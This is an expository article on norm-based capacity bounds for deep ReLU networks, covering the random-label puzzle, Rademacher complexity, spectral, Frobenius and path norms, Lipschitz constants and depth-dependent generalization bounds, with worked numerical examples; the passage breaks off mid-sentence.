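# Norm-based capacity measures for deep networks and the difficulty of computing their Lipschitz constants

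## Capacity, weight norms and the Lipschitz constant

A neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and repeats this layer by layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The goal is a low error on new data, and researchers try to bound that error in advance using statistical learning theory. Older bounds for networks grow with the number of weights. Norm-based capacity measures use the magnitudes of the weights instead, and many of them contain an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change of input.

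### The random-label puzzle

The best-known evidence against measuring capacity by counting weights comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, then trained them again with the same settings after replacing every training label with a random one. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights fitted both sets of labels perfectly. Its accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance, after training on the random ones. The architecture and the number of weights were the same in both runs, so neither can explain why only one generalized.

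The number of weights does not rank architectures well either. A fully connected network with three hidden layers had slightly more weights (1,735,178) but classified only 52.39% of new images correctly.

Memorizing takes far fewer weights than this. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights that can reproduce any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. Its hidden units all project the input onto the same direction, chosen so that no two examples land on the same point. Their thresholds alternate with the projected examples, so each successive unit is active on one fewer example. The matrix of hidden outputs is then triangular with a nonzero diagonal, so one can solve for the output weights exactly. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, the network needs 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network has.

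Counting parameters can also understate capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, cite the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has only one parameter but can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way as $\alpha$ varies.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the random-label result that bounds using the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks fail to generalize. A useful bound therefore needs further information, such as margins or norms. Norms are a natural candidate, but in the same experiment, weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, raised the Inception network's accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. An explicit penalty is therefore not what makes the network generalize, though training might still favour small weights without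 one. For example, in linear models with more coefficients than examples, gradient training started from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

### Capacity, margin and the generalization gap

The networks here are layered ReLU networks. With weight matrices $W_1$ to $W_L$, such a network computes

$$f(x)=W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x))),$$

where $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, the ReLU, acts on each entry separately. Each row of a matrix before the last holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit; a unit is active when its input is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. The input has dimension $d$, the hidden layers have width $h$, and there are $L-1$ of them. A small two-layer example is $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$. Practical networks also add a constant, the bias, to each unit. Biases move the points at which units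 switch on, but they do not enter any of the norms below.

The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. For the Inception network it was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

The capacity of a class of functions is its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate it with a buyer who sorts mangoes into good and bad by colour and softness. Straight lines through the colour-softness square can produce all eight labellings of three mangoes that do not lie on one line, but they can never produce all sixteen labellings of four mangoes. Quadratic curves can produce more labellings, and polynomials of unlimited degree can fit any labels on any number of distinct mangoes.

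Rademacher complexity turns this into a number for a given sample. Draw a random sign $s_i=\pm1$ for each example, find the function in the class that correlates best with the signs, and average over the draws:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_s\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

A class with one function has a Rademacher complexity of zero. The class of the two constant functions $+1$ and $-1$ has a complexity of about 0.08 on 100 examples, because random signs rarely balance exactly. A class that can produce every pattern of signs has a complexity of 1.

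The complexity matters because it bounds the gap. In the form given by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, the bound for a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{gap}\le 2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample. At 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$ the second term is about 0.02, so nearly everything depends on the first. And here the random-label experiment bites: as Zhang and colleagues point out, a class that fits random labels perfectly has complexity close to 1. The bound then allows a gap of 2, when no gap can exceed 1.

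Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that capacity is a property of a class, whereas a norm is a property of a single network, and they know of no theorem that goes directly from the simplicity of one fitted model to good generalization. One way around this is to bound the capacity of a smaller class, made up of all networks whose norm is at most some value $c$. Since nobody knows the trained network's norm in advance, the usual approach is to prove the bound for a sequence of values of $c$ at once, which makes the bound slightly weaker for each value.

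The size of the weights means little without the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network scores a cat picture 4.1 for cat, 3.0 for dog and lower for every other class, the margin is 1.1. Multiplying the last matrix by ten multiplies both its norm and the margin by ten but doesn't change the predicted classes. Norm-based bounds therefore either divide by the margin $\gamma$ or fix it at 1.

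### Norms of a weight matrix

The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the greatest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. For the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 4, the spectral norm is 4 and the Frobenius norm is 5.

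Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, work with a family of group norms that has two settings, $p$ and $q$:

$$\|W\|_{p,q}=\Big(\sum_i\Big(\sum_j|W_{ij}|^p\Big)^{q/p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The inner sum measures the incoming weights of one unit, and the outer sum combines the units. Setting $p=q=2$ gives the Frobenius norm. Setting $q=\infty$ replaces the outer sum with a maximum over units, so the norm limits each unit's incoming weights separately. On the diagonal matrix above, $\|W\|_{1,1}$ is 7 and $\|W\|_{1,\infty}$ is 4.

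To get one number for a network, one can add the layers' norms or multiply them. Multiplication has an advantage for ReLU networks. Because $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for any $c>0$, one can multiply one layer by $c$ and divide the next by $c$ without changing the function. The product of the norms stays put, while a sum can become as large as one likes. Neyshabur and colleagues show that the two are equivalent once the layers are in balance:

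$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_{p,q}^q\Big)^{1/q}\ \ge\ L^{1/q}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_{p,q}\Big)^{1/L},$$

with equality when all layers have the same norm, which rescaling can always arrange. A limit on total squared weights, the quantity in weight decay, is thus also a limit on the product of Frobenius norms.

### The Lipschitz constant as the largest gradient

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $K$ with $\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le K\|x-y\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm. For a linear map, $K$ is the spectral norm of its matrix. Restricting $x$ and $y$ to a given set of inputs gives a local Lipschitz constant, which can be much smaller.

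The Lipschitz constant is a semi-norm on functions. Doubling $f$ doubles it, and the Lipschitz constant of $f+g$ is at most the sum of those of $f$ and $g$. It is not a norm because it is zero for every constant function, not just the zero function, so adding 5 to $f$ doesn't change it.

For a ReLU network it has a concrete form. Fix which hidden units are active and the network becomes an affine map, $f(x)=Ax+c$. Each pattern of active units that occurs on an open set of inputs defines a linear region, and $A$ is the Jacobian there, the matrix of partial derivatives (for a single output, the gradient). The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these Jacobians:

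$$K=\max_{\text{regions }r}\|A_r\|_2.$$

The proof is short. The straight segment between two inputs crosses finitely many regions, and on each piece the output changes by at most $\|A_r\|_2$ times the length of the piece, so the total change is at most the largest norm times the length of the segment. This bound is attained inside the region with the largest norm, where moving in the direction that $A_r$ stretches most changes the output at exactly that rate. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state the formula for all Lipschitz functions, using Rademacher's theorem that such functions are differentiable almost everywhere.

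The chain rule can give the wrong slope where a ReLU's input is exactly zero, because the ReLU has no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give the example $2x-\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$, which equals $x$ everywhere and so has constant 1. PyTorch sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at $x=0$. No region has that slope, because both units are off only at $x=0$. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost all weight settings avoid this problem, in the sense that the chain rule then returns only limits of nearby Jacobians or averages of such limits.

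Following the formula, one can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly by listing the regions and taking the largest norm. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this by splitting the regions layer by layer. The number of regions can grow like $h^{(L-1)d}$, so listing them is infeasible with thousands of input dimensions.

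### The product bound

On a region, the chain rule gives the Jacobian as a product,

$$A_r=W_L\,D_{L-1}\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1\,W_1,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit of layer $k$ and a 0 for every inactive one. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and no $D_k$ has norm above 1. Hence

$$K\le\|W_L\|_2\,\|W_{L-1}\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2.$$

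This is the product bound, which holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation function. Scaman and Virmaux trace it to a paper on adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues. They also explain that it is exact only when the direction in which one layer's output is largest becomes, after the activations, the direction that the next layer stretches most. Each $D_k$ can only shrink or delete entries, so it can do little to align the two directions.

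### A network with three hidden units

Take

$$f(x)=\sigma(3x_1)+\sigma(2x_2)+\sigma(-2x_1+x_2),$$

with units A, B and C in that order. Their weight vectors are $(3,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(-2,1)$, and each output weight is 1. The gradient on a region is the sum of the vectors of the active units. Three units allow eight subsets.

| Active units | Summed weight vector | Length | An input with this pattern |
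|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, −3) |
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | (1, −1) |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | none exists |
| C | (−2, 1) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (−1, −1) |
| A, B | (3, 2) | √13 ≈ 3.61 | (1, 1) |
| A, C | (1, 1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | none exists |
| B, C | (−2, 3) | √13 ≈ 3.61 | (−1, 1) |
| A, B, C | (1, 3) | √10 ≈ 3.16 | (1, 3) |

Six of the eight activation patterns occur. B cannot be active alone, because $-2x_1+x_2$ is positive when $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$, so C is active too. A and C cannot be active without B, because then $x_2>2x_1>0$. The largest gradient length among the six patterns is $\sqrt{13}$, so the Lipschitz constant is about 3.61. For example, from $(1,1)$ to $(4,3)$ the output rises from 5 to 18, a change of 13 over a distance of $\sqrt{13}$. If both inputs must be negative, only C can be active, and the local constant is about 2.24.

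The steepest regions are not the ones where everything is active. C's vector partly cancels A's, so turning C off makes the function steeper.

In this example, taking the maximum over all eight subsets would have given the same result without checking which of them occur. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* why this works for any two-layer network with positive output weights. The sums of the weight vectors, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, fill a polygon (in higher dimensions, a zonotope). Its corners are exactly the gradients that occur, and the point of a polygon farthest from the origin is always a corner. Here the polygon is a hexagon, and the two impossible sums lie inside it. When the output weights have both signs, this method can fail, as it does for the function of Jordan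 and Dimakis, where the impossible pattern has the steepest slope.

The product bound multiplies the largest singular values of the two weight matrices. The first matrix has the three weight vectors as rows, and its largest singular value is $\sqrt{9+\sqrt{20}}\approx3.67$. The second is $(1,1,1)$, with norm $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. The bound is therefore about 6.36, which is 1.76 times the true constant. The product of Frobenius norms is larger, at $\sqrt{18}\cdot\sqrt3\approx7.35$.

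The slack arises because the directions in which the two layers stretch most are not aligned. The first layer stretches most along $(0.97,-0.23)$, where the inputs to the three units are roughly 2.92, −0.46 and −2.18. The last layer responds most strongly to three equal numbers, but the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero and leaves a single active unit, with slope 3.

The product bound also depends on which weights are used to represent the function. Dividing each unit's incoming weights by the square root of their norm and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the function and its Lipschitz constant unchanged, but lowers the bound from 6.36 to about 6.07.

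### Bounding capacity and computing the measure

Discussions of Lipschitz constants often conflate whether a given norm measure bounds capacity with whether it can be computed, although answering one question does little to answer the other.

Some norm-based measures are easy to compute but do not bound capacity. Every group norm with finite $p$ and $q$ can be computed in one pass over the weights. But Neyshabur and colleagues prove that when $1/p+1/q<1$ and there are at least two hidden layers, sufficiently wide networks can fit any labels on arbitrarily many points with margin 1 and an arbitrarily small product of norms. One such case is a limit on the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights ($p=2$, $q=\infty$). The Frobenius norm ($p=q=2$) is the boundary case, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and their capacity bound for it does not depend on width.

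Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP. A small constant also does not by itself guarantee small capacity. Luo and colleagues write that the generalization gap scales with the Rademacher complexity and that the complexity scales with the Lipschitz constant $K$, but the second claim is too strong. Their bound on the complexity, $\sqrt2K$ times the largest 1-norm of an input, does not depend on the sample size $n$, so it does not improve with more data. The class of $K$-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1 is a direct counterexample. If the training inputs all lie at least $2/K$ apart, this class contains a function that fits any given pattern of ±1 values on them, so its Rademacher complexity is 1, the same as for a class that memorizes.

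The product of spectral norms is quick to compute because each layer's norm can be found separately by repeated matrix-vector multiplication. Margin bounds for deep networks use this product and other norms of the weights instead of the exact Lipschitz constant, so the NP-hardness of computing that constant does not make the bounds hard to evaluate.

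## Proofs that bounded weight norms limit capacity

Early theory tied the number of training examples a network needs to its number of weights. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1988) proved that if a network of $N$ threshold units and $P$ weights misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of its training examples, it will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new ones. This requires a number of training examples at least of order $(P/\varepsilon)\log(N/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is more than ten examples per weight. The Inception network in the random-label experiment instead had about 33 weights per example.

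Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. The result covers sigmoid units, whose activation function is smooth and bounded, and assumes that the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to at most $A$. The conference version, Bartlett (1996), gives the rate. The probability of misclassification exceeds an estimate closely related to the squared training error by an amount of order

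$$(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, ignoring further logarithmic factors. The number of weights does not appear, so the layers can be as wide as one likes. But the exponent is severe: doubling $A$ multiplies the bound by 64 with three layers and by $2^{55}$ with ten.

For a linear function $w\cdot x$ the dependence on the norm is much milder, and the later proofs for deep networks all end by reducing to this case. Let $\|w\|\le M$ and let every input have length at most $B$. For given signs, the best $w$ points along the signed sum of the inputs, so

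$$\hat{\mathfrak R}=\frac Mn\,\mathbb E_s\Big\|\sum_i s_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Mn\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because the signs are independent, so the cross terms in the squared length average to zero. The bound does not depend on the input dimension. With $M=10$, $B=1$ and 50,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.045.

### The layer-by-layer induction

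Neyshabur and colleagues carried this argument to $L$ layers using their group norms, which take the $p$-norm of each unit's incoming weights and then the $q$-norm over units. Consider all networks of width $h$ with a single output for which the product of the layers' group norms is at most $M$. Let $p^*$ be the dual exponent, given by $1/p+1/p^*=1$, and write $[z]_+$ for $\max(0,z)$. Then

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}\le M\,\big(2h^{[1/p^*-1/q]_+}\big)^{L-1}\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_{\text{lin}},$$

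where $\hat{\mathfrak R}_{\text{lin}}$ is the complexity of linear functions whose weight vector has $p$-norm at most 1. For $p=2$ this is at most $B/\sqrt n$, by the calculation above.

The proof removes one layer at a time, starting at the output. The last layer is a single row of weights applied to the vector of hidden outputs. For fixed signs and fixed earlier layers, the best row of $p$-norm 1 achieves the $p^*$-norm of the signed sum of the hidden-output vectors. It remains to bound this norm.

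Each entry of the signed sum belongs to one hidden unit. Let $a_j$ be the norm of unit $j$'s incoming weights, and let $t$ be the largest entry that any unit with incoming weights of norm 1 can produce. Since the ReLU satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for $c\ge 0$, unit $j$'s entry is at most $a_jt$. The signed sum therefore has $p^*$-norm at most $t\|a\|_{p^*}$, while the layer's constraint bounds $\|a\|_q$.

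Width matters at this step only when $q>p^*$. If $q\le p^*$, then $\|a\|_{p^*}\le\|a\|_q$, and it is best to put all the weight into the single most useful unit, so a wide layer achieves no more than a layer of one unit. If $q>p^*$, spreading the weight evenly over all $h$ units is better by a factor of $h^{1/p^*-1/q}$. The condition $q\le p^*$ is the same as $1/p+1/q\ge1$. It holds for the Frobenius norm, for the sum of all absolute weights, and for a limit on the 1-norm of each unit's incoming weights. It fails for a limit on each unit's Euclidean norm, where every layer after the first multiplies the bound by $2\sqrt h$, or 20 at width 100.

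This leaves the complexity of a single hidden unit, which is a network with one layer fewer and a ReLU on top. A standard result, the contraction lemma, lets us remove the ReLU if we multiply the bound by 2. Repeating these steps $L-1$ times gives the formula.

The factor of 2 in $2^{L-1}$ comes from an absolute value in the proof. A norm ignores the sign of each entry, so the proof must control how strongly a unit correlates with the random signs in either direction. If the activation function is antisymmetric, meaning $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, the class contains the negative of every function in it, so the absolute value doesn't increase the complexity. Neyshabur and colleagues prove a bound without the $2^{L-1}$ for that case when each unit's 1-norm is limited. ReLU outputs are never negative, so this argument doesn't apply to them. The paper also gives an example with three data points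 in which forming signed averages of functions and then applying the ReLU raises the complexity (in its version, with the absolute value) by a twelfth. A bound proved by passing the plain complexity from one layer to the next must therefore grow with depth.

### Fitting every labelling with small norms

Neyshabur and colleagues showed that the width factor is real, rather than a weakness of the proof, by constructing networks that shatter the $n=2^d$ inputs whose entries are all $\pm1$, meaning that the networks realize every labelling of these points with margin 1.

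The first hidden layer has one unit per point. The unit's weight vector is the point itself and its threshold can be set at $d-1$. On its own point the inner product is $d$, so the unit outputs 1; on any other point it is at most $d-2$, so the unit outputs 0. The output weights are the desired labels. The first layer has group norm $d^{1/p}n^{1/q}$ and the second $n^{1/p}$, so the product is

$$d^{1/p}\,n^{1/p+1/q}.$$

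Thresholds are biases and don't count towards the norms.

For the Frobenius norm the product is $n\sqrt d$, and the upper bound limits how much smaller it could be. For two-layer networks with a Frobenius product of at most $M$, the complexity is at most $2M\sqrt d/\sqrt n$. A class that shatters the points has complexity at least 1, so $M$ must be at least $\sqrt n/(2\sqrt d)$. A Frobenius product of $M$ is therefore enough to shatter roughly $M$ points but not many more than $M^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Neyshabur and colleagues leave this gap open.

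The construction needs a small change for deeper networks, because another ReLU would set the negative outputs to zero. The second layer can instead output 2 for positive labels and 0 for negative ones. These values then pass unchanged through any number of one-unit layers with weight 1, and 1 is subtracted at the end. This change at most doubles the product.

Replacing the unit in the second layer with $h$ copies of itself, and having the next layer average them with weights $1/h$, leaves the function unchanged. The copies multiply the second layer's group norm by $h^{1/q}$, and the averaging row, with norm $h^{-1/p^*}$, replaces a weight of 1, so the product changes by a factor of $h^{1/q-1/p^*}$. This factor is 1 for the Frobenius norm, but below 1 when $1/p+1/q<1$. When the limit is on the Euclidean norm of each unit's weights and $h=10{,}000$, for example, the product falls by a factor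 of 100, and each additional layer allows the same reduction again. In this case, wide enough networks can shatter the points with an arbitrarily small product, so the width factor is necessary.

Depth causes a separate problem when the limit applies to the sum of the weights instead of the product, as in weight decay. If the squared weights sum to $Lr^2$, the product of the Frobenius norms can reach $r^L$, while shattering $n$ points requires a product of only about $2n\sqrt d$. With $r=2$, ten layers allow a product of 1,024, enough to shatter 128 points. Twenty layers allow a product of about a million, enough for 65,536 points, although the sum of the squared weights has only doubled from 40 to 80. So at a constant average weight per layer, the number of examples needed for generalization grows exponentially with depth. Neyshabur and colleagues show that this remains true even if the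 limit is on the sum of all absolute weights, the strictest norm in the family.

A function class with small capacity can still be hard to learn. The same paper also proves, under standard hardness assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions that two-layer networks realize with margin 1 and a product of per-unit 1-norms only slightly above $d$.

### From exponential depth to its square root

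Limiting the product avoids the growth of $r^L$, but the bound above still contains $2^{L-1}$. An example in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) suggests that this factor is unnecessary. If every layer has a single unit, a network of any depth computes the same function as one ReLU unit scaled by the product of the weights, so its capacity can't depend on depth once the product is fixed.

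Their proof still peels off layers one at a time but does it inside an exponential. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$n\hat{\mathfrak R}\le\frac1\lambda\log\,\mathbb E_s\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i s_if(x_i)\Big).$$

Each layer costs a factor of 2 as before, but now the factor multiplies the expectation inside the logarithm. After $L$ layers the accumulated $2^L$ contributes only $(L\log2)/\lambda$. What remains is the linear case, the length of the signed sum of inputs, which is tightly concentrated around its mean and contributes at most $MB\sqrt n+\lambda M^2B^2n/2$. The best choice of $\lambda$ gives

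$$\hat{\mathfrak R}\le\frac{MB\big(\sqrt{2L\log2}+1\big)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $M$ now limits the product of the Frobenius norms. At ten layers the depth factor falls from 512 to 4.7, and at fifty layers from about $6\times10^{14}$ to 9.3. Golowich and colleagues prove a similar bound for the product of the largest row 1-norms. Its depth factor is $2\sqrt{L+1+\log d}$, and it holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation function that is zero at zero.

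The bound can also be made independent of depth if the product of the layers' spectral norms is at least $S$. Let $M$ be the upper bound on the product of their Frobenius norms. The ratio of a layer's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is at least 1, and equals 1 only when the matrix has rank 1. These ratios multiply to at most $M/S$, so at least one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of at most $(M/S)^{1/r}$. If $M/S=100$ and $r=50$, this limit is about 1.10, so that layer is nearly of rank 1. Replacing it with an exact rank-1 matrix changes the output only slightly.

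A rank-1 layer passes on a single number. Everything after it is therefore a Lipschitz function of one variable, and such functions have low complexity however many layers compute them. Only the layers before it count, and there are fewer than $r$ of these. Balancing the approximation error against the complexity of the first $r$ layers gives a bound of order

$$MB\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/S)}{\sqrt n}},$$

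ignoring logarithms of $n$. Neither width nor depth appears, but the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Leaving aside constants and logarithms of $n$, it beats the $\sqrt L$ bound only when $L$ exceeds $\sqrt n\log(M/S)$. At 50,000 examples that means hundreds of layers, so for most networks the depth-free bound is of theoretical interest only.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, gets rid of most of the depth factor without the slower rate. Let $\rho_k$ be the product of the first $k$ spectral norms divided by the product of the first $k$ Frobenius norms, with $\rho_0=1$. Sellke applies the exponential argument to successive blocks of layers and uses the spectral norms to control how much the complexity fluctuates between blocks. The result is

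$$\hat{\mathfrak R}\le\frac{15MB}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\rho_0+\rho_1+\cdots+\rho_{L-1}}.$$

The sum is at most $L$, and it approaches $L$ only if almost all the early layers are nearly rank 1. Otherwise $\rho_k$ shrinks geometrically and the sum stays near a constant.

### The cost of the Frobenius norm

Depth also affects the bound through the product of the layer norms. In a ten-layer network of width 100 in which every singular value is 2, each layer has spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm $\sqrt{100\cdot4}=20$. The product of the spectral norms is 1,024, and that of the Frobenius norms is about $10^{13}$. With unit-length inputs and a margin of 1, the Frobenius bound falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds about $10^{26}$, even without a depth factor.

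The factors that multiply the product and $B/\sqrt n$ are small by comparison:

| Bound | Limit on each layer | Factor | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Frobenius norm | $2^{L-1}$ | 512 |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{2L\log2}+1$ | 4.7 |
| Sellke | Frobenius and spectral norms | $15\sqrt{\sum_k\rho_k}$ | 15.8 |

In this example $\rho_k=10^{-k}$, so the sum is 1.11 and depth no longer matters in Sellke's bound. But because of the constant 15, Sellke's bound is smaller than Golowich and colleagues' bound only for networks with more than 158 layers.

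Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a bounded product of Frobenius norms is restrictive, because the product is at least $2^L$ if every layer has a norm of at least 2. They also prove that limiting only the spectral norms isn't enough, since the complexity can then be as large as a constant times $B\sqrt{h/n}$ times the product of the spectral norms, which grows with the width $h$. (For more than one layer, their example needs an activation function that doesn't act on each entry separately, so it is not a ReLU network.) Bounds that use the product of spectral norms therefore add another measure of the weights.

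*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound for deep networks that uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer and only the spectral norms of the others. The bound does not depend on the width or the input dimension, so it is independent of the network's size if the depth is fixed. Its drawback is the number of examples it requires. For the simpler class on which the result builds, with a Frobenius norm limit of $R$ and a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$, this number is exponential in $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and a matching lower bound shows that this cannot be improved.

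### Rescaling a single unit

All the products above have a defect that has nothing to do with depth. They do not change when one rescales a whole layer, but they can change when one rescales a single ReLU unit, multiplying its incoming weights by $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$:

$$\frac vc\,\sigma(c\,w\cdot x)=v\,\sigma(w\cdot x).$$

The function stays the same. In the earlier example with three hidden units,

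$$f(x)=\sigma(3x_1)+\sigma(2x_2)+\sigma(-2x_1+x_2),$$

choosing $c=10$ for the first unit turns its weight vector into $(30,0)$ and its output weight into 0.1. The product of the Frobenius norms rises from 7.35 to 42.7 and the product of the spectral norms from 6.36 to 42.6.

The product of the spectral norms can exceed the network's Lipschitz constant by any amount. For example, if one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, and another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000, the network outputs zero everywhere, but the product of the spectral norms is a million.

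Weight decay partly corrects this during training, because it favours the rescaling with the smallest sum of squared weights. For two-layer networks, Neyshabur and colleagues show that this sum is smallest when each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, and that the minimum is twice the sum, over hidden units, of the incoming norm times the outgoing norm. In the example, the sum of these products is $3+2+\sqrt5\approx7.24$, so the best rescaling lowers the sum of squared weights from 21 to about 14.5.

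### The path norm

The path norm is the sum, over every path from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along that path. Every path through a unit contains one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel and rescaling the unit leaves the path norm unchanged. In the example, the four paths with nonzero weight have products 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the path norm is 8. With $c=10$, the first product is still $30\times0.1=3$.

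The number of paths is astronomical. Ten layers with 3,072 inputs, width 100 and one output have about $3\times10^{21}$ of them. But there is no need to list them. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, a paper on a training method that is unaffected by rescaling, rearrange the sum so that it takes a single forward step. Replace every weight by its absolute value and feed in a vector of ones:

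$$\phi_1=|W_L|\,|W_{L-1}|\cdots|W_1|\,\mathbf 1.$$

In the example, the hidden units receive 3, 2 and 3, and the output is 8. The version with squares follows the same steps with squared weights, then takes a square root, which gives $\sqrt{18}\approx4.24$.

Rescaling the units changes the product of the weight matrices' largest row 1-norms, and the path norm is the smallest product that can be reached this way. In the example, the largest row 1-norms of the two matrices are 3 and 3, so their product is 9. If each unit is rescaled so that its incoming weights have 1-norm 1, the output weights become 3, 2 and 3, and the product falls to $1\times8=8$, which is the path norm.

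Capacity bounds for per-unit 1-norms therefore carry over. Neyshabur and colleagues obtained one with a factor of $2^{L-1}$. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) credits Barron and Klusowski with reducing the factor to $\sqrt{L+\log d}$ for layered networks with one output. Only the 1-norm version gives bounds that don't depend on width. With squares in place of absolute values, the copying construction applies again and wide networks can fit anything.

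The path norm also limits slopes. On a linear region, the derivative of $f$ with respect to one input entry is the sum of the signed products along the active paths that start there. Adding absolute values over all paths can only give something larger, so for a network with one output

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\phi_1\,\max_j|x_j-y_j|.$$

In the example, the steepest slope in this sense is 5, on the regions with gradients $(3,2)$ and $(-2,3)$, and the bound is 8. Since no entry of $x-y$ exceeds the Euclidean norm of $x-y$ in absolute value, 8 also bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, whose true value is 3.61. The product of spectral norms gives a tighter Euclidean bound, 6.36. The path norm never exceeds the product of row 1-norms, but it can exceed the product of spectral norms. The squared-path norm does not bound the Lipschitz constant, because the sum of $h$ identical units $\sigma(x)$ has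 slope $h$ but a squared-path norm of $\sqrt h$.

Bounding only a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits its slopes, gives a much weaker capacity bound than also using the fact that its weights are small. Gonon and colleagues point out that generic bounds for Lipschitz functions shrink only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, halving such a bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data. Their own bound for the path norm shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ because it also uses the fact that the function is a network with small weights.

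If two units take input from the same earlier unit, giving each its own copy of that unit leaves the path norm unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that a network in which every hidden unit feeds exactly one other unit can always achieve the smallest path norm for a given function. Penalizing the path norm therefore does not favor reusing features, although reuse is one of the usual arguments for depth.

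### Skip connections and pooling

Most image classifiers have components beyond a plain stack of layers. Skip connections add an earlier layer's output to a later one, and pooling units return the maximum or average of several inputs. Gonon and colleagues extend the path norm to any ReLU network whose connections contain no loops, including networks with these components, biases and several outputs.

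Skip connections only create paths of different lengths. For example, the function $x+2\sigma(3x)$ has one path of weight 1 and another of weight 6, so its path norm is their sum, 7. A bias is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and an average over $k$ inputs is a linear unit with weights $1/k$.

The forward-pass formula does not work for networks with max-pooling. If a pooling unit receives 3 and 2 during the pass with absolute weights, it returns 3, but the path norm counts both paths, so the unit should return 5. Gonon and colleagues fix this by making every pooling unit add its inputs during that pass.

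The capacity proof needs more work, because there are no layers to peel off and the only constraint is on whole paths. They first rescale every unit so that its incoming weights have norm 1, which the path norm permits, and then peel off units in groups according to their type. For a network without pooling or biases, a 1-Lipschitz loss and input entries between $-B$ and $B$ with $B\ge1$, the expected generalization gap is at most

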